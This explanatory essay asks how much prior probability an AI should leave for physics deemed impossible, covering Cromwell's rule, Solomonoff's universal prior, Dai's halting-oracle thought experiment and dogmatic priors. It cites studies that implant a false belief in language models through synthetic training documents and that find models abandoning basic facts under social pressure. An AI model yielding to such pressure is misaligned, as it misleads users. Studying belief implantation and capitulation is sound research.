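# Should AI systems be able to believe physics that humans currently consider impossible?

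## What would it mean for an AI to be able to believe impossible physics?

Before an AI system that learns from observation receives its first data, its design or training already makes some accounts of the world more credible to it than others. Accepted physics deserves a very large share of that initial confidence, since its laws have survived more testing than almost any other human claim. It is less clear whether accepted physics deserves all of it. Accepted theories have been proven wrong before, and a system that gives every alternative a probability of zero cannot learn that it has happened again. But taking every alternative seriously makes a system easier to fool. Designers therefore have to decide how much probability to leave for physics that humans consider impossible, and most of the tools for that decision come from probability theory.

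The computer engineer Wei Dai illustrated the problem with a story in a mailing list post, *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). Aliens offer to sell Earth sealed boxes that correctly determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever, which no computer can do. Human scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no fault, but the AI that guards Earth against interstellar fraud announces that the probability of such a box is zero, so the sample must have answered every query correctly by chance.

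The AI in the story does its arithmetic correctly, but it starts with a probability of zero, and every later step keeps it there. Dai's moral was that people do not reason this way, because enough successful tests would eventually convince them.

### Senses of "impossible"

When physicists call something impossible, they usually mean that well-tested laws contradict it. A perpetual-motion machine would break the conservation of energy or the second law of thermodynamics, and a faster-than-light signal would conflict with special relativity. Such a judgment is only as strong as the tests behind it, and it applies only to the conditions those tests covered. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010), argues that evidence can show that a mathematical description of nature is excellent, but never that it is true, so the most a physicist can say is that faster-than-light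 travel is impossible "to our best current knowledge".

Other things count as impossible because of a theorem. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as one showing that a set of physically motivated assumptions conflicts with certain predictions of a theory, so that at least one assumption must be given up. The proof can be valid without showing which one. Hossenfelder's example is the Coleman–Mandula theorem of 1967, which restricts how the symmetries of space and time can combine with the other symmetries of particle physics. Theorists found a type of symmetry that the theorem's assumptions did not cover, and this loophole led to a large research field, supersymmetry, though whether nature has this symmetry is a separate question. In an older case, from quantum mechanics, several theorems were supposed to rule out "hidden variables", underlying properties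 that would complete the quantum description. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) recounts that John Bell opened the paper containing his own famous theorem by arguing that those earlier results fell far short of ruling them out.

The two senses overlap. The light-speed limit for massive particles is a theorem within special relativity, and Hossenfelder lists it as one, but people are confident that it holds in the world because relativity has been tested. In both cases a reasoner can at least state the forbidden hypothesis and give it some small probability.

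The alien box is impossible because of how Dai's AI reasons, which has little to do with physics. The AI assigns probabilities only to worlds that some computer program could generate, and no program can do what the box does. The box therefore lies outside the AI's *hypothesis space*, the set of hypotheses to which a reasoner can give any probability at all. The human scientists in the story can still consider the hypothesis. Dai noted that basing the AI on a more powerful imaginary computer would not solve the problem, since still more powerful devices would lie outside its hypothesis space. The same problem can arise without an uncomputable box. If an agent's only model of the world is a simulator with energy conservation written into it, the agent cannot represent a machine that creates energy, however often it watches one run.

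### How evidence moves a belief

A reasoner's *prior* is the probability it gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence in question, and its *posterior* is the probability after taking that evidence into account. The statistician Dennis Lindley, in *Philosophy of Statistics* (2000), points out that both words are relative, since today's posterior is tomorrow's prior. What connects them is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule takes its simplest form when one writes probabilities as odds:

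posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A medical example from *Bayes' rule*, on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates this. Suppose one person in 100,000 in some population has HIV, and a screening test comes out positive for 99.7% of those who have the virus and 0.2% of those who do not. A positive result is then about 500 times more likely if the person is infected, which raises the odds of infection from 1:100,000 to about 1:200. Although the result is strong evidence, infection was so unlikely beforehand that a person who tests positive still has less than a 1% chance of having the virus.

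The same rule applies to physics that humans consider impossible, but with more extreme numbers. Evidence that is 10¹⁵ times more probable if the strange hypothesis is true than if it is false would raise a prior of 10⁻¹² to odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour. It would raise a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ only to about 10⁻⁸⁵, which is practically no change. A prior of zero would stay at zero, because zero times any finite number is zero.

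The same calculation is easier to follow in *bits*. One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, and a belief at even odds is at 0 bits. The reasoner can then add bits instead of multiplying ratios, and evidence of 10¹⁵ to 1 adds about 49.8 bits whatever odds the reasoner starts from.

| Prior probability | Prior in bits | Evidence in bits | Posterior in bits | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
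| 10⁻¹² | −39.9 | +49.8 | +10.0 | odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | −332.2 | +49.8 | −282.4 | probability of about 10⁻⁸⁵ |
| 0 | −∞ | +49.8 | −∞ | 0 |

A probability of zero is therefore different in kind from a very small one. It is infinitely far down the scale, so no finite amount of evidence can raise it.

Dai's box shows how quickly evidence can accumulate. It takes one query an hour. If the scientists ask it about programs whose behaviour they already know, a lucky guesser would get each answer right half the time, so each correct answer provides one bit of evidence against luck. Fifty correct answers in a row, which would take a little over two days, give odds of slightly more than 10¹⁵ to 1 against luck. If luck were the only alternative, a reasoner who began with a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would reach even odds after 332 correct answers, in about two weeks. But a trick or a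 faulty test could produce the same run of correct answers, and further successes don't count against those explanations. In practice, the chance of fraud or error limits how large a likelihood ratio can get, so a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ may be as immovable as zero.

### How small may a prior be?

Lindley named the ban on zero probabilities Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". In *Philosophy of Statistics* he adds the rule to the laws of probability. A claim may have probability 1 only if it follows logically from what one knows, so it may have probability 0 only if logic excludes it. In his best-known illustration, from *Making Decisions* (quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*), he advises the reader to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese", perhaps one in a million, since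 otherwise an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change the reader's mind.

Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* mentions that some people would apply the rule to logic and arithmetic too. This has some merit for no-go theorems, since people make mistakes in proofs.

But the rule is weaker than it looks, because it excludes only a prior of zero. A prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the green cheese satisfies it as fully as Lindley's one in a million, although the astronauts would need vastly more samples. Lindley offered his figure as an illustration and did not derive it. The rule also helps only with hypotheses that the reasoner can express, and a designer who gives every listed hypothesis a positive probability may still have left out the true one.

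An argument about catastrophes comes closer to supplying a minimum. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of some disaster at one in a billion. What the report really gives is the probability of the disaster on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument, the probability that matters is

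P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not-A) P(not-A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The chance of both is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

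When a theory rules X out, P(X | A) is zero and only the second term remains. "Impossible" therefore means impossible provided that the theory is adequate, the model built on it is adequate, and the calculation is correct. Each of these has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of published papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. As an example of inadequate theory, they cite Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. He could not have accounted for heat from radioactive decay, because nobody knew about it.

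Physicists do quote probabilities too low to allow for a flawed argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the particle physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. If the safety argument has even one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, that figure can be right only if the probability of disaster given the flaw is below 10⁻³⁶, and it is hard to see what could justify such a number. Independent arguments for the same conclusion help, since all of them would have to fail together. The published safety case for the collider used several, and Ord and colleagues commend it for that but maintain that it should not settle the question.

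For physics, this argument gives good support to the general idea that accepted theory might fail somewhere, but much less to any particular strange hypothesis. The floor is P(not-A) multiplied by P(X | not-A), and the second factor can be tiny. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on the same theme, gives the example of a lottery that may be fixed, but with no more reason to think it is fixed in favour of Bob than of anyone else. If a one-in-a-thousand chance of theory failure is spread evenly over a million ways of failing, each gets a probability of 10⁻⁹. If it is spread over 10⁹⁷ ways, each gets 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small to be a useful floor.

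A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. Physicists ran a collider at Brookhaven in the United States for five years on a safety argument that had a gap. It treated the Earth's long survival as evidence that the collisions were harmless, although nobody would be here to consider the evidence if the Earth had been destroyed. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this, they still estimated the risk at below 10⁻¹² a year.

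Ord and colleagues do not propose a universal minimum, and they accept that very small probabilities can be sound; otherwise nobody could run a lottery. They also turn the argument on themselves. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong, the remaining 10% is enough to lift the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million. What survives, I think it is fair to say of the argument, is a burden of proof

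 on anyone who proposes a figure like 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for a hypothesis they can state in a sentence.

### What it is for an AI to believe something

The word "believe" is fairly easy to apply to some AI systems. A designer can build an agent that stores a probability for each hypothesis, updates it by Bayes' rule and uses it to make choices. Lindley's *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980) gives such probabilities a practical meaning. A person is offered two gambles for the same prize. They win the first if a certain event occurs, and the second if a ball drawn at random from an urn is white. If they are indifferent between the gambles when 40 of the 100 balls are white, their probability for the event is 0.4. The same test works on a machine, and in an agent designed this way one can also read the probability directly.

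Researchers can't read a language model's degree of belief directly, so they have to infer it from what the model does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether this inference is useful. They gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, in three fields that ranged from kidney-disease screening to the party game Werewolf. They inferred a single degree of belief per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. This suggests that capable models have something that behaves enough like a degree of belief to be useful. A model's stated confidence needs a separate check, which *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) provides. If a model's choices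 track the truth better than its stated probabilities can explain, the model has information that its statements leave out.

The hardest requirement for belief is consistency across tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained language models on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true. They then tested whether a model used the claim in distantly related tasks, whether it held to the claim under challenge, and whether its internal activity resembled its response to true statements. One claim was that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of the accepted inverse square law. The resulting model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. There is therefore no single answer to whether the model believes the cube law. In *Can you make models believe false facts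 in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) count a model as believing a claim only if it also uses the claim as its own knowledge, and they score an answer as a failure if it attributes the claim to the prompt. This condition excludes a model that calculates correctly in a fictional universe only because it is following the user's instructions.

A reasonable working definition is that a language model believes a claim to the extent that it consistently relies on the claim in its answers, reasoning and actions, without just assuming it for the sake of argument.

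A system is *able* to believe in the alien box if some body of evidence that it might really encounter would bring it to a high posterior, even if it is now almost certain that no such box exists. This ability is different from being persuadable. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) reports conversations in which every model tested withdrew some basic claim, such as that the Earth is round or that 2 + 2 = 4, although newer models held out longer. The researchers appealed to friendship and to general doubts about whether a model can know anything, and gave no evidence against the claims themselves. A user's plea for trust is about as probable on a round Earth as on a flat one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely change the odds. A model that gives in to such a plea is showing compliance, which may be poor evidence of whether it could learn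 new physics.

Whether to act on a belief depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the belief is to be true. People insure houses they don't expect to burn down, and an agent that weighs outcomes by probability times value can act on the promise of an enormous payoff while thinking the promise almost certainly false. An agent can also fail to act on what it believes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which a language model moving through a small grid of walls and doors correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. An AI that came to believe a strange result on good evidence could likewise fail to use it, or it could sensibly hold back from anything irreversible.

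### The trade-off

People usually describe the choice as one between a *narrow prior*, which gives zero or negligible probability to hypotheses far from accepted theory, and a *broad prior*, which gives usable probability to a very wide range of them. Measuring odds and evidence in bits makes the choice more exact. Suppose an AI will act on a strange hypothesis once its odds reach 1,000 to 1, or about +10 bits. Suppose also that if the hypothesis is true, at most 50 bits of evidence for it are available after allowing for error and fraud. If the AI's prior is below −40 bits, or roughly 10⁻¹², it will never act on the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is true.

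The main reason to give impossible-seeming physics a low prior is the risk of deception. Chance alone is a minor danger, because the probability of meeting evidence that favours a false hypothesis by 10¹⁵ to 1 is at most 1 in 10¹⁵. But a deceiver who can forge 30 bits of evidence that the AI will take as genuine can make it believe any false hypothesis with a prior above −20 bits, or about one in a million. If the prior is between −40 and −20 bits, the AI can resist the forgery and still learn the truth from honest evidence. If the deceiver can forge 50 bits, as much as honest evidence can provide, no prior allows the AI to do both.

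Two further problems arise even inside the interval. Probabilities must add up to 1, so at most a trillion mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a prior of 10⁻¹², and any probability given to a strange hypothesis is taken from accepted physics. Also, at a prior of 10⁻¹², a promised payoff a trillion times the ordinary stakes can compete with ordinary concerns before any evidence has come in. Lowering the prior makes the AI less vulnerable to forged evidence and long shots, but with a prior below −40 bits, in this example, the AI can no longer come to act on the hypothesis even if it is true.

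## Can any prior leave room for every possible physics?

A designer who settles on a minimum prior such as 10⁻¹² still has to decide which hypotheses should receive it. A list written by hand would include only hypotheses the designer had thought of. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published a prior that needs no such list, because it covers every theory whose predictions a computer could work out. The AI in Dai's story of the alien box uses a version of this *universal prior*, but even this prior doesn't cover the box.

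### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's approach represents everything an agent observes as one string of 0s and 1s. Each computer program that could produce such a string, or compute probabilities for it, is a hypothesis about the world. One program might simulate the solar system under the inverse square law of gravity and print what a telescope would record. Another might do the same with an inverse cube law. Laws that involve chance, such as radioactive decay, are represented by programs that compute probabilities.

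Each program gets a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. A ten-bit program gets 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. As long as no program is the beginning of a longer one, the weights add up to at most 1, as probabilities must. The agent then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Programs that gave little probability to what happened lose weight, and the others determine the odds for the next bit.

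Write M(x) for the probability that the whole mixture of programs gives to a string of observations x, and μ(x) for the probability of x under some particular law μ. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes this law. Then

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

The inequality holds because M(x) is a sum over all programs of non-negative terms, and the right-hand side is one of those terms. Mathematicians say that M *dominates* μ.

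This modest inequality has a strong consequence. Suppose a predictor pays a penalty of −log₂ p bits whenever something happens to which it gave probability p. An outcome it thought 50% likely costs one bit, and an outcome it gave one chance in 1,024 costs ten. Taking logarithms of both sides of the inequality gives

total loss of M ≤ total loss of μ + K(μ)

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg sets out this proof in a survey chapter (2026, in *Solomonoff Induction*). If the true law takes 500 bits to write down, an agent with the universal prior loses at most about 500 bits more than an agent that knew the law from the start, however long they observe. If the law is also deterministic, each observation that the agent thought was 50% likely or less adds at least one bit to its loss, so there can be at most about 500 such observations.

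A rival theory's starting odds against accepted physics depend on the difference in length between their programs. If accepted physics took 460 bits and a strange rival took 500, the rival would start at odds of 1 to 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Its weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, is far smaller than the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that seemed as hard to move with evidence as zero, but the weight of accepted physics is tiny too. Each extra bit of description requires one extra bit of evidence to offset it. The universal prior therefore gives more of the chance of theory failure to the failures that are short to state, instead of spreading it evenly over 10⁹⁷ possible failures.

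The length of a law's shortest description depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can simulate any other through a translation program, so changing the language changes K(μ) by no more than the translator's length. This is the *invariance theorem*. But translators can be long. In a language whose basic commands all conserve energy, a violation might take thousands of extra bits to describe. Sterkenburg stresses that for any given string the gap between two languages can be as large as one likes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, add that if the shortest program in a language is longer than m bits, the guarantee doesn't rule out an error on each of the first m observations.

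The agent's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1, but they can still fail to converge on individual strings. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends earlier examples of such strings to a wider class of laws. These exceptions do not affect the limit on total loss, which holds for every string.

### Why the alien box gets zero

The box is supposed to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Such a device is called a *halting oracle*, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do its job. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, then does the opposite. It would run for ever if the prediction was that it stops, and stop if the prediction was that it runs for ever, so the prediction would be wrong in both cases.

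No program can correctly predict every answer a true oracle gives, so the universal prior assigns no weight to the hypothesis that the box is correct on every query.

Dai's AI then concludes that the sample box must have been lucky, but this part of the story is unfair to the universal prior. A computer could have produced any finite run of correct answers. The box might be an extremely fast machine that runs each program for a vast number of steps and then answers "runs for ever" if the program is still going. This hypothesis is short to state, and a few dozen tests would make it far more credible than luck. It is also difficult to refute, because scientists can confirm that a program stops by watching it, but they need a proof to confirm that it never stops.

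Hal Finney raised a similar doubt on the same mailing list (Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*). He asked how well anyone could test the box if the aliens had found an efficient way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. No one knows whether such a method exists; this is the P versus NP question. If the aliens had one, they could quickly find any reasonably short proof that a program never stops, and so pass most of the tests that humans could check, without any new physics.

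### Moving the gap upwards

If the hypotheses are programs that can consult a halting oracle, the alien box gets a non-negligible prior but, as Dai noted, still more powerful devices do not. By Turing's argument, none of these enhanced programs can tell, for every enhanced program, whether it will stop. Sterkenburg confirms that no level of the standard hierarchy of increasingly powerful oracles yields a universal predictor that belongs to its own class of permitted methods.

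Dai had earlier tried to cover the whole hierarchy at once by replacing programs with descriptions in the language of set theory, in which mathematicians can define all these oracles. A description of l symbols, in an alphabet of n symbols, would add n^(−l) to the prior probability of whatever it described. He then noticed that even this prior gives zero probability to a device that can decide whether any given statement of set theory is true, because no finite description in set theory picks out that device.

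The reason is a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, which Dai cited when he returned to the subject in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a LessWrong essay. Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, the language would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not true. A prior built from descriptions in such a language therefore cannot include a device that reports which of that language's sentences are true.

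One commenter objected that zero is the right probability. If the device is part of the universe and reports truths about it, someone can ask the device whether it is about to answer "no", and no consistent reply is possible. Dai replied that his device reports only on sentences of a particular logic, and that describing a universe that contains the device takes a richer language, so no paradox follows. The commenter then proposed a substitute device that the logic could describe, but Dai found a sentence on which the two devices would give different answers. Dai's original reply seems sufficient, because the device can't contradict itself if it doesn't report on itself.

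His other argument adapts Berry's paradox, a puzzle about phrases such as "the smallest number not definable in under twelve words". For any prior P over the whole numbers, there is a smallest number to which P assigns less than some extremely small probability. That description is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions ought to assign the number a much higher probability. Since this holds for any P, no prior favours everything with a short description. Commenters replied that a description nobody can use to compute a number is no reason to give that number any probability. Dai asked how they could be so sure that no uncomputable physics would let someone find the number and present it to them.

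If P is uncomputable, this argument depends on the possibility already at issue in the alien box, so it adds little support of its own. If P is computable, the commenters' reply fails, because a short program can use P to search for the number, which means the prior has badly underrated something computable.

### Does it matter if the box gets zero?

An agent might predict the box well without being able to represent what it is. Suppose the scientists ask about the first million programs in some standard order, which takes 114 years at one query an hour. A program can reproduce all the correct answers if it contains the number of queries and the number of queried programs that stop. It runs all million side by side until the given number have stopped, and the rest must run for ever. Each of the two numbers takes about 20 bits. By the dominance inequality, the universal prior loses roughly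 40 bits over the million answers, plus a fixed amount for the rest of the program, whereas someone guessing by coin toss would lose a million bits.

An ideal agent with the universal prior would therefore come to expect the box's next answer to be right, though it might still expect the box to fail on some sufficiently hard query. Suppose someone asks about a program that searches through all whole numbers for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, and the box answers that the program runs forever. A person who believes the box is always right would take this as proof of the conjecture, but an agent that thinks the box is a very fast computer would conclude only that no counterexample turned up within the machine's limits.

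A wrong picture of physics could also lead to poor choices about which experiments to do next, even if it predicts the results of past ones well. A comment on *An additional problem with Solomonoff induction*, another LessWrong essay, imagines stones that flash at random when tapped. If someone breaks a stone in two, the halves flash in identical sequences. An AI learns to predict one half from the other but believes that the first half sends signals to the second, so it keeps trying to build a faster-than-light communicator. An AI using the universal prior wouldn't have to make this mistake, since a program could generate one random sequence and give it to both halves.

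A discussion under *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* offers a subtler defence. Some programs in the mixture can reason, and a program can reason about a halting oracle even though it cannot compute one. If such a program predicts best, it gains weight, and an agent guided by it will behave much as if it believed in the oracle. That might count as belief under the working definition used for language models, which is based on what a system consistently relies on, although the prior itself still assigns the oracle zero probability.

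People probably could not do any better. The limit on total loss compares the mixture with each program as a predictor, and it holds even if the data come from an uncomputable world. If a computer could in principle reproduce a physicist's reasoning, then one of those programs reasons as the physicist does, and the agent's total loss exceeds the physicist's by at most the length of that program. A physicist who comes to believe in the box therefore gains no lasting advantage in prediction.

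This is a good reply to the claim that an ideal agent with the universal prior would be left behind, though the program for a physicist might be very long. The guarantee also doesn't cover which experiments an agent will choose, and an agent must be able to use the universal prior to benefit from it.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued in a reply to Dai under the same title that a finite mind can never distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with the resources I have", so it should give both the same probability (Goertzel, 2005). He concluded that induction can be formalized after all, provided that probabilities refer to evidence that a particular mind could experience. But the universal prior gives zero probability to a true oracle and a positive probability to a computer that is merely very fast. By Goertzel's standard, it is therefore the wrong model of induction for a finite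 mind, which is much of what Dai had argued.

*An additional problem with Solomonoff induction* puts random sources and halting oracles in the same mathematical class, because no program can produce a truly random sequence, and argues that the universal prior cannot reliably tell them apart. Yet quantum physics suggests that random sources exist, while nothing in known physics suggests that halting oracles do. Commenters pointed out that the prior does rank the two correctly, because "each outcome has probability one half" is a very short program, so a random source gets a high prior while a true oracle gets none. But the essay's author considers a halting oracle very improbable and would change that opinion after a huge amount of proper testing, which a prior of zero does not allow.

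### Why no computer can use the universal prior

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. He showed that two reasonable demands on such a logic conflict: it should eventually learn any pattern a computer could generate, and a computer should be able to carry it out. His argument applies to every learning machine anyone could build.

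Given a predictor, the proof constructs a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 50%. For example, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). If we choose 1 when both bits are equally likely, the construction runs as follows.

| Bits so far | Rule's probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability the rule gave that bit |
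|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence is 101010, repeating forever. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. A better predictor would learn to expect alternation, but the same construction produces a different sequence that it also fails to predict. Because the predictor is a program, the sequence is computable too, by a program that need only be a few lines longer than the predictor. The predictor incurs a log loss of at least one bit on every observation and never learns the law that generates the sequence.

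The diagonal argument proves that no program can be open to every computable law, so every design excludes some law, whether or not anyone knows which. It doesn't identify any realistic physics that an AI would be unable to learn, because there is no reason to think that nature runs a copy of the AI's software and does the opposite of what it predicts. An adversary with a copy of the AI, however, could deliberately construct a sequence that contradicts its predictions.

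The universal prior escapes Putnam's proof only because no computer can calculate it. Calculating it exactly would require knowing which programs will ever produce the observed string, which runs into the halting problem again. Sterkenburg explains that a computer can produce a series of estimates that approach the correct prediction, but it can't in general tell how close the latest estimate is. A working AI has to stop and use the estimate it has. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, so Putnam's proof applies to it.

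Supporters of the universal prior usually answer the complaint about programming languages by saying that priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate. They answer the complaint about computability by saying that computers can approximate the prior. Sterkenburg reports that Sven Neth argued in 2023 that they can't give both answers. The proof of convergence requires the two priors to agree on which possibilities have zero probability. But every computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The two then aren't guaranteed ever to agree, and shared evidence can even increase their disagreement. Two AIs that approximate the universal prior in different ways could study the same anomalies indefinitely and reach opposite conclusions.

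Sterkenburg himself is more critical of the advice to approximate the universal prior. Any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of programming language and limit on computing time, so the advice rules out none of them. He thinks it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Every usable learning method has some restrictive bias, and he would rather designers think about which bias they are building in.

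He is right that the mathematics does not determine which approximation is best. But in physics, the case for including many hypotheses is stronger than he allows. For example, the designer of the agent whose simulator has energy conservation built in could easily have avoided that bias.

### A hypothesis the agent never tests

Even an agent that gives every computable world positive probability can fail to learn if learning requires it to act. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose the action with the highest expected future reward. They show that an unlucky choice of universal prior, which they call a *dogmatic prior*, can make AIXI follow almost any fixed rule of behaviour for as long as it expects more than a minimal reward from doing so.

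Suppose the rule is "never run the experiment that might contradict accepted physics". We can add one more hypothesis, the trap, to an ordinary universal prior. The trap makes the same predictions as the ordinary prior until the agent breaks the rule, and predicts a reward of zero from then on. We give the trap a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. With ε = 0.01, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the trap.

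The new prior still gives every computable world a positive probability, including the real one, where the experiment is harmless. But while the agent keeps to the rule, everything it sees is equally probable with and without the trap. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 however long it observes. If rewards run from 0 to 1, breaking the rule has an expected value of at most 1/101, or just under 0.01, because it earns at most 1 without the trap and 0 with it. If keeping to the rule has an expected value above 0.01, the agent keeps to it and never learns that the experiment is harmless.

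*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to a wider class of priors. It pairs each possible world with a copy that behaves identically until the agent breaks the rule, and gives the copy much more weight. Both constructions are artificial, and a designer is unlikely to produce either in such a pure form by accident. It is easier to imagine a milder version, in which an AI starts out convinced that a certain kind of experiment is catastrophic and so avoids the experiment that could correct that belief.

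Extra exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. If the odds favored the trap over the ordinary prior by 100 to 1, the agent would ignore the trap in about one of every hundred draws, and a single experiment would then refute it if it weren't real. But Thompson sampling would also eventually lead the agent into a real trap.

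### Hypotheses nobody has formulated

There are 2⁵⁰⁰ strings of 500 bits, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, and no physical computer could examine more than a negligible fraction of them. The universal prior can therefore give positive weight to a law that no scientist or AI has ever considered. When Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth, for example, no scientist had considered radioactive decay.

People can come up with hypotheses they hadn't considered before. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai observes that humans invented the universal prior and later came to suspect it was wrong, but a machine built to maximize expected utility with that prior could never reach this conclusion. The machine can only move probability between the hypotheses it already has. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* suggested studying how humans arrived at the idea of uncomputability to find out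 how an AI might do the same.

A modest alternative is to reserve some probability for the hypothesis that none of the theories anyone has seriously proposed is true. The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this *catch-all hypothesis* in his essay *Scientific Inference* (1970). But updating on new evidence with Bayes' rule requires knowing how probable that evidence is if the catch-all is true, and the catch-all makes no definite prediction.

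Suppose accepted theory has a probability of 99%, and the catch-all, which covers all the theories nobody has thought of, has 1%. An anomaly appears that had a one in a million chance under accepted theory. If its chance under the catch-all was one in a thousand, the probability of the catch-all rises to about 91%. If it was one in a million, the probability stays at 1%. If it was one in a billion, the probability falls to about 0.001%. The correct chance under the catch-all would be an average over all the theories it covers, weighted by their priors, and nobody can calculate that.

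A designer could invent a likelihood, for instance by assuming that if the catch-all is true, an instrument with 100 possible readings is equally likely to show any of them. But this turns the catch-all into a specific and rather bad theory, that anything might happen at any time. The anomaly then counts about 13 bits in favour of the catch-all, but each ordinary reading that accepted theory predicts with near certainty counts between 6 and 7 bits against it, so two ordinary readings cancel the anomaly.

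How much probability to reserve is partly a historical question. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fit the evidence of their day equally well and were later accepted. His main cases come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, but he finds the same pattern in physics, where the evidence for Newtonian mechanics also supported theories nobody had yet conceived. If this record is a guide, the catch-all should get far more than one chance in a billion in questions about the fundamental nature of matter or gravity.

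The record gives much less support to any particular machine that current physics rules out. Relativity replaced Newton's account of space and time, but its predictions are almost identical to his at everyday speeds and in weak gravity. A theory no one has thought of yet would also have to reproduce the results of past experiments. One can consistently think it quite likely that today's fundamental theories are wrong and very unlikely that anyone will build a perpetual-motion machine.

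In *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn propose open-minded Bayesianism, which gives rules for a reasoner who expects to need new theories. They represent the catch-all, the hypothesis that every stated theory is false, with a set of probability assignments, so the reasoner doesn't have to invent a single number for its likelihood. This makes the absolute probability of accepted theory indefinite too, but the reasoner can still compare stated theories exactly, because the catch-all drops out of the ratio of their probabilities. When someone formulates a new theory, the reasoner takes its prior from the catch-all's probability and keeps the ratios between the old theories unchanged. Evidence already collected can then count for or against the new theory.

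Suppose accepted theory has a probability of 89%, a known rival 10% and the catch-all 1%. A new theory might take 0.4% from the catch-all, leaving 0.6% for theories nobody has proposed yet, while accepted theory stays 8.9 times as probable as the rival. The rule does not determine the 0.4% share. Someone who already knows the anomalies can also tailor a theory to fit them, so old evidence has to be weighed carefully. The new theory cannot start with more probability than the catch-all had. If the designer had reserved only 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the theory would still have no realistic chance once someone thought of it.

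## How have physicists recognized real anomalies, and missed them?

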